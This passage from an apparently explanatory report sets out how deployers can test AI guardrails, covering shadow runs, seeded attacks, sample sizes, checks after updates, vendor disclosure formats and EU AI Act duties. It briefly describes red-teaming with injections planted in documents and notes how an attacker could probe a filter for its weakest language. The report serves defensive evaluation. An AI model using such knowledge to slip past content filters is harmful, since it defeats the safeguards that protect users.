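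The same formula works for recall, but the weights are then each slice's share of violations, which few deployers know. They can still use the per-slice results to bound overall recall. If recall is between 70% and 95% in every slice, overall recall must fall in that range whatever the mix of violations, provided the per-slice rates carry over to deployment.

### A trial on the deployer's own traffic

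Disclosures can't replace a test on the deployer's own traffic. A deployer should write down its policy, threshold and pass mark before running that test, so that the results don't influence them.

1. **Shadow run.** The guardrail screens live traffic for a few weeks without blocking anything.
2. **Review of flags.** People check the flagged requests against the policy, without seeing the guardrail's scores.
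3. **Review of unflagged requests.** People also check a random sample of what the guardrail let through.
4. **Seeded attacks.** Testers send known violations through the same channels that real attackers could use.
5. **Repetition.** The deployer reruns the test after every update to the guardrail, the main model or the software between them.

Suppose a retailer's assistant receives 100,000 requests during the shadow run and the guardrail flags 300. Reviewers judge 220 of the flags wrong and 80 right. The false positive rate is about 0.22%, with an interval of 0.19% to 0.25%. This precise estimate requires only 300 reviews, because a request that the guardrail didn't flag can't be a false positive.

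Microsoft advises customers to compare a suspected error with the category definitions first, then try changing the severity settings or writing a custom category, and only then send the details to its support team. This order helps separate a policy mismatch from a model fault.

The retailer learns much less about misses. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged requests and find one violation, the best estimate is 33 misses in total and a recall of 71%. The interval for recall runs from about 30% to 99%, and reading enough traffic to narrow it would be expensive.

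Seeded attacks are an easier way to get evidence on recall. If the guardrail catches 170 of 200 different seeded violations, its recall on attacks of that kind is 85%, give or take 5 points. If the assistant reads documents, testers should plant injections in them, and some testers should be free to change their attacks after a refusal. Because the guardrail blocks nothing in shadow mode, testers should use a test copy of the system that can't send real payments or emails.

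Lakera's trial plan for customers covers attack data, benign data, the choice of policy and integration. Lakera estimates that tests on fixed datasets take less than a week and a full trial takes two to four weeks. Customers adjust their policy after measuring its error rates on representative data, so the plan would be stronger if they kept a separate dataset for the final measurement. It would also be stronger if they repeated the trial after updates, which the plan doesn't mention.

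### How many requests a trial needs

By the rule of three, a deployer needs about 3,000 acceptable requests with no false positives to support a promised rate below 0.1%, because at a true rate of 0.1% the chance of seeing none in 3,000 requests is about 5%. The deployer needs about 4,750 requests if there is one false positive and about 6,300 if there are two. An assistant that receives 50 requests a day would take two months to reach 3,000.

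The zero-error test is hard to pass even for a good guardrail. One with a true false-positive rate of 0.05%, half the promised maximum, would get through 3,000 requests without a false positive only 22% of the time. It would need a rate of about 1 in 13,000 to have an 80% chance of passing. One or two false positives therefore don't prove that the vendor's claim is false. A longer test that allows a few errors would be fairer.

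Microsoft suggests starting with 50 rows or images per category and repeating the process. If a tool wrongly flags none of 50 acceptable items, its true rate of wrongful flags could still be as high as about 6%. A sample this size is sensible for finding gross mistakes in the setup, but it can't confirm the low error rates that vendors advertise.

### After an update

In Leong's example, a classifier's accuracy can drop from 95% to 80% without producing an error message, because correct labels rarely arrive in real time.

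Rerunning the same labelled requests on the new version shows which decisions changed. Suppose the old version wrongly flagged 6 of 3,000 acceptable requests and the new one wrongly flags 12, having corrected 4 of the old errors and made 10 new ones. The new version is worse on this set, but 14 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that it is worse in general. The deployer should examine the 10 new errors, which may have an obvious common cause, and also test a fresh sample of traffic, since customers' requests will have changed too.

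ANSI (2026), the American standards body, describes an August 2026 NIST draft that could help organisations plan such work. The draft sets out a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives instead of generic tests.

### How existing formats compare

*Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes Mozilla.ai's machine-readable record for guardrail scores, which covers several items on the list, including the dataset version, the threshold rule and known contamination. The record also shows whether a score came from a publication or from Mozilla.ai's own tests, and leaves missing scores blank instead of entering zero. But the sample record gives a single F1 score without counts, a base rate or results by slice, so a deployer couldn't reweight the score.

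AWS publishes service cards for its AI services and models, according to its *Resources that promote AI transparency*, but it doesn't seem to have published one for Bedrock Guardrails. The cards include example results on a dataset that represents a common use case. *Amazon Titan Text Premier*, the card for a language model, defines effectiveness for a use case by the model's results on test prompts specific to that use. A similar card for Bedrock Guardrails could replace "up to 88%" with a result for a specific use, such as an English-language banking assistant.

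Microsoft's note on Azure AI Content Safety covers policy and limitations well. It defines each category and severity level, lists eight supported languages and includes advice to test on real data before deployment. Microsoft gives no error rates because, it says, no estimate of accuracy applies to every use. That is a good reason to leave out a single average, but it only weakly supports leaving out all error rates, since Microsoft could publish separate ones for different languages and kinds of text. Microsoft also says that results are more accurate for shorter texts, but does not say by how much.

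NIST released its main 2026 guidance on benchmarks, the voluntary AI 800-2, as a draft on January 30 and doesn't seem to have published a final version yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists deployers among the intended readers and divides the practices into choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft's advice covers external validity, confidence intervals or standard errors, and properly qualified claims, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Guardrail vendors could adopt all of this, but the guidance concerns automated benchmarks for language models and agents, so they would still have to work out how to report a filter's thresholds or the effort of human attackers.

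International guidance has a similar gap. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes safeguard testing, red teaming and the interpretation of results from its July best-practice document. Vendors have useful templates for individual items, but none of these formats covers the whole list.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to make some of these disclosures, but mainly for high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

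The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the accuracy for which they tested the system "and which can be expected", and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Providers must therefore claim that their test results can be expected to hold in deployment, and state some limits of that claim. They must describe the test data and the results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

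Under the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it with its metrics, and keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. The systems must also resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Recital 74, which guides interpretation, urges providers to avoid misleading statements when they communicate these metrics (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). None of these provisions specifically calls for error curves, label agreement or hours of red teaming.

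The duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most guardrails probably aren't high-risk systems on their own, but one could qualify as a safety component. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act defines a safety component partly as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A filter that stops a talking toy from giving a child dangerous instructions seems to fit that definition. The same filter in a shop's customer-service assistant would probably not be high-risk, because the assistant is neither a regulated product nor a listed use.

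Guardrail vendors are more likely to encounter the Act as suppliers. Suppose a company sells a hiring system and buys a guardrail to screen applicants' messages. The company and the vendor must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*, paragraph 4). CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this duty covers suppliers of tools, services and components as well as models. The company could use the agreement to demand error rates by language or advance notice of updates, but the Act leaves the details to the two parties. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would be a good place for a standard list of disclosures.

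Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A component with open weights may not qualify for the exemption, since some vendors attach conditions to the use of their weights. A company that builds a high-risk product around an exempt guard model must still meet its own duties, so it may need to run the missing tests itself.

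Article 25 also requires some suppliers to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to provide access for testing. This duty applies when another company takes over as provider, for example by turning a general assistant into a hiring tool. It wouldn't normally cover the sale of a guardrail, and the original provider can avoid it by clearly ruling out high-risk uses.

A newer rule affects guardrails more directly. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk in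 the specific case, including foreseeable attempts at circumvention. An image generator's provider would therefore be unwise to rely on a filter's average benchmark score. It needs evidence from its own generator, but the rule doesn't require the provider or the filter's vendor to publish that evidence.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Vendors worry that detailed results would help attackers. An attacker who saw a table with 95% recall in English and 60% in another language would know which language to use. But an attacker who can query the product would learn this anyway, because at 60% recall an attack gets through after two or three attempts on average. Secrecy is more useful against an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts, and a vendor has good reason to withhold its exact wording until it has a fix. False positive rates by slice are much less sensitive.

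Vendors can give the sensitive results to an auditor or to customers under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could also do the reweighting. The chemical company would submit its traffic mix and receive the answer, 2.7%, without seeing the rate for each slice. The auditor would have to limit requests, because anyone with answers for three suitably different mixes could solve for all three rates.

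Guardrails could also be tested on data their vendors haven't seen. NIST has started a programme that does this for AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It initially covers models that process images and text, but a similar programme for guardrails could publish error rates by slice without revealing the prompts. Deployers would still need a description of the prompts to judge whether the test resembled their own traffic.

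Customer privacy is a strong reason not to publish logged conversations, but most items on the list are counts and descriptions. Very small slices can still identify a customer. If only one customer sends legal questions in Estonian, a row for those questions reveals something about that customer's business. Vendors can merge slices with fewer than about 100 acceptable requests. Deployers would lose little information, because even a result of no false positives in 100 requests is compatible with a false positive rate of 3%. The merged slice should be clearly described, or it may hide the group a deployer cares about.

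The amount of labelling is a more serious obstacle. Five languages, six subjects, three lengths and four channels make 360 combinations, and testing 3,000 acceptable requests in each would take more than a million labelled requests. A vendor could instead report results for each language, subject, length and channel separately, which requires only 18 groups, and test a few combinations that seem risky. Labelling 3,000 requests at a minute each would take 50 hours, while Red Hat's classifier test ran in just under three minutes on a laptop. If 200 customers each did that labelling, they would spend 10,000 hours, so it makes sense for the vendor to do as much as possible once and share the results.

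More detailed reporting also gives vendors more results to choose from. Suppose a guardrail has a 1% false positive rate in each of 20 slices, and the vendor tests 300 acceptable requests per slice. There is about a 63% chance that at least one slice shows no false positives, and the vendor could advertise "zero false positives" for that slice. To prevent this, vendors can publish their slices and pass marks before testing, then report every result, including those from tests they abandoned. An auditor could check the published results against the full records. If a vendor lists a slice as untested, deployers with that kind of traffic would know to start their own trial there.
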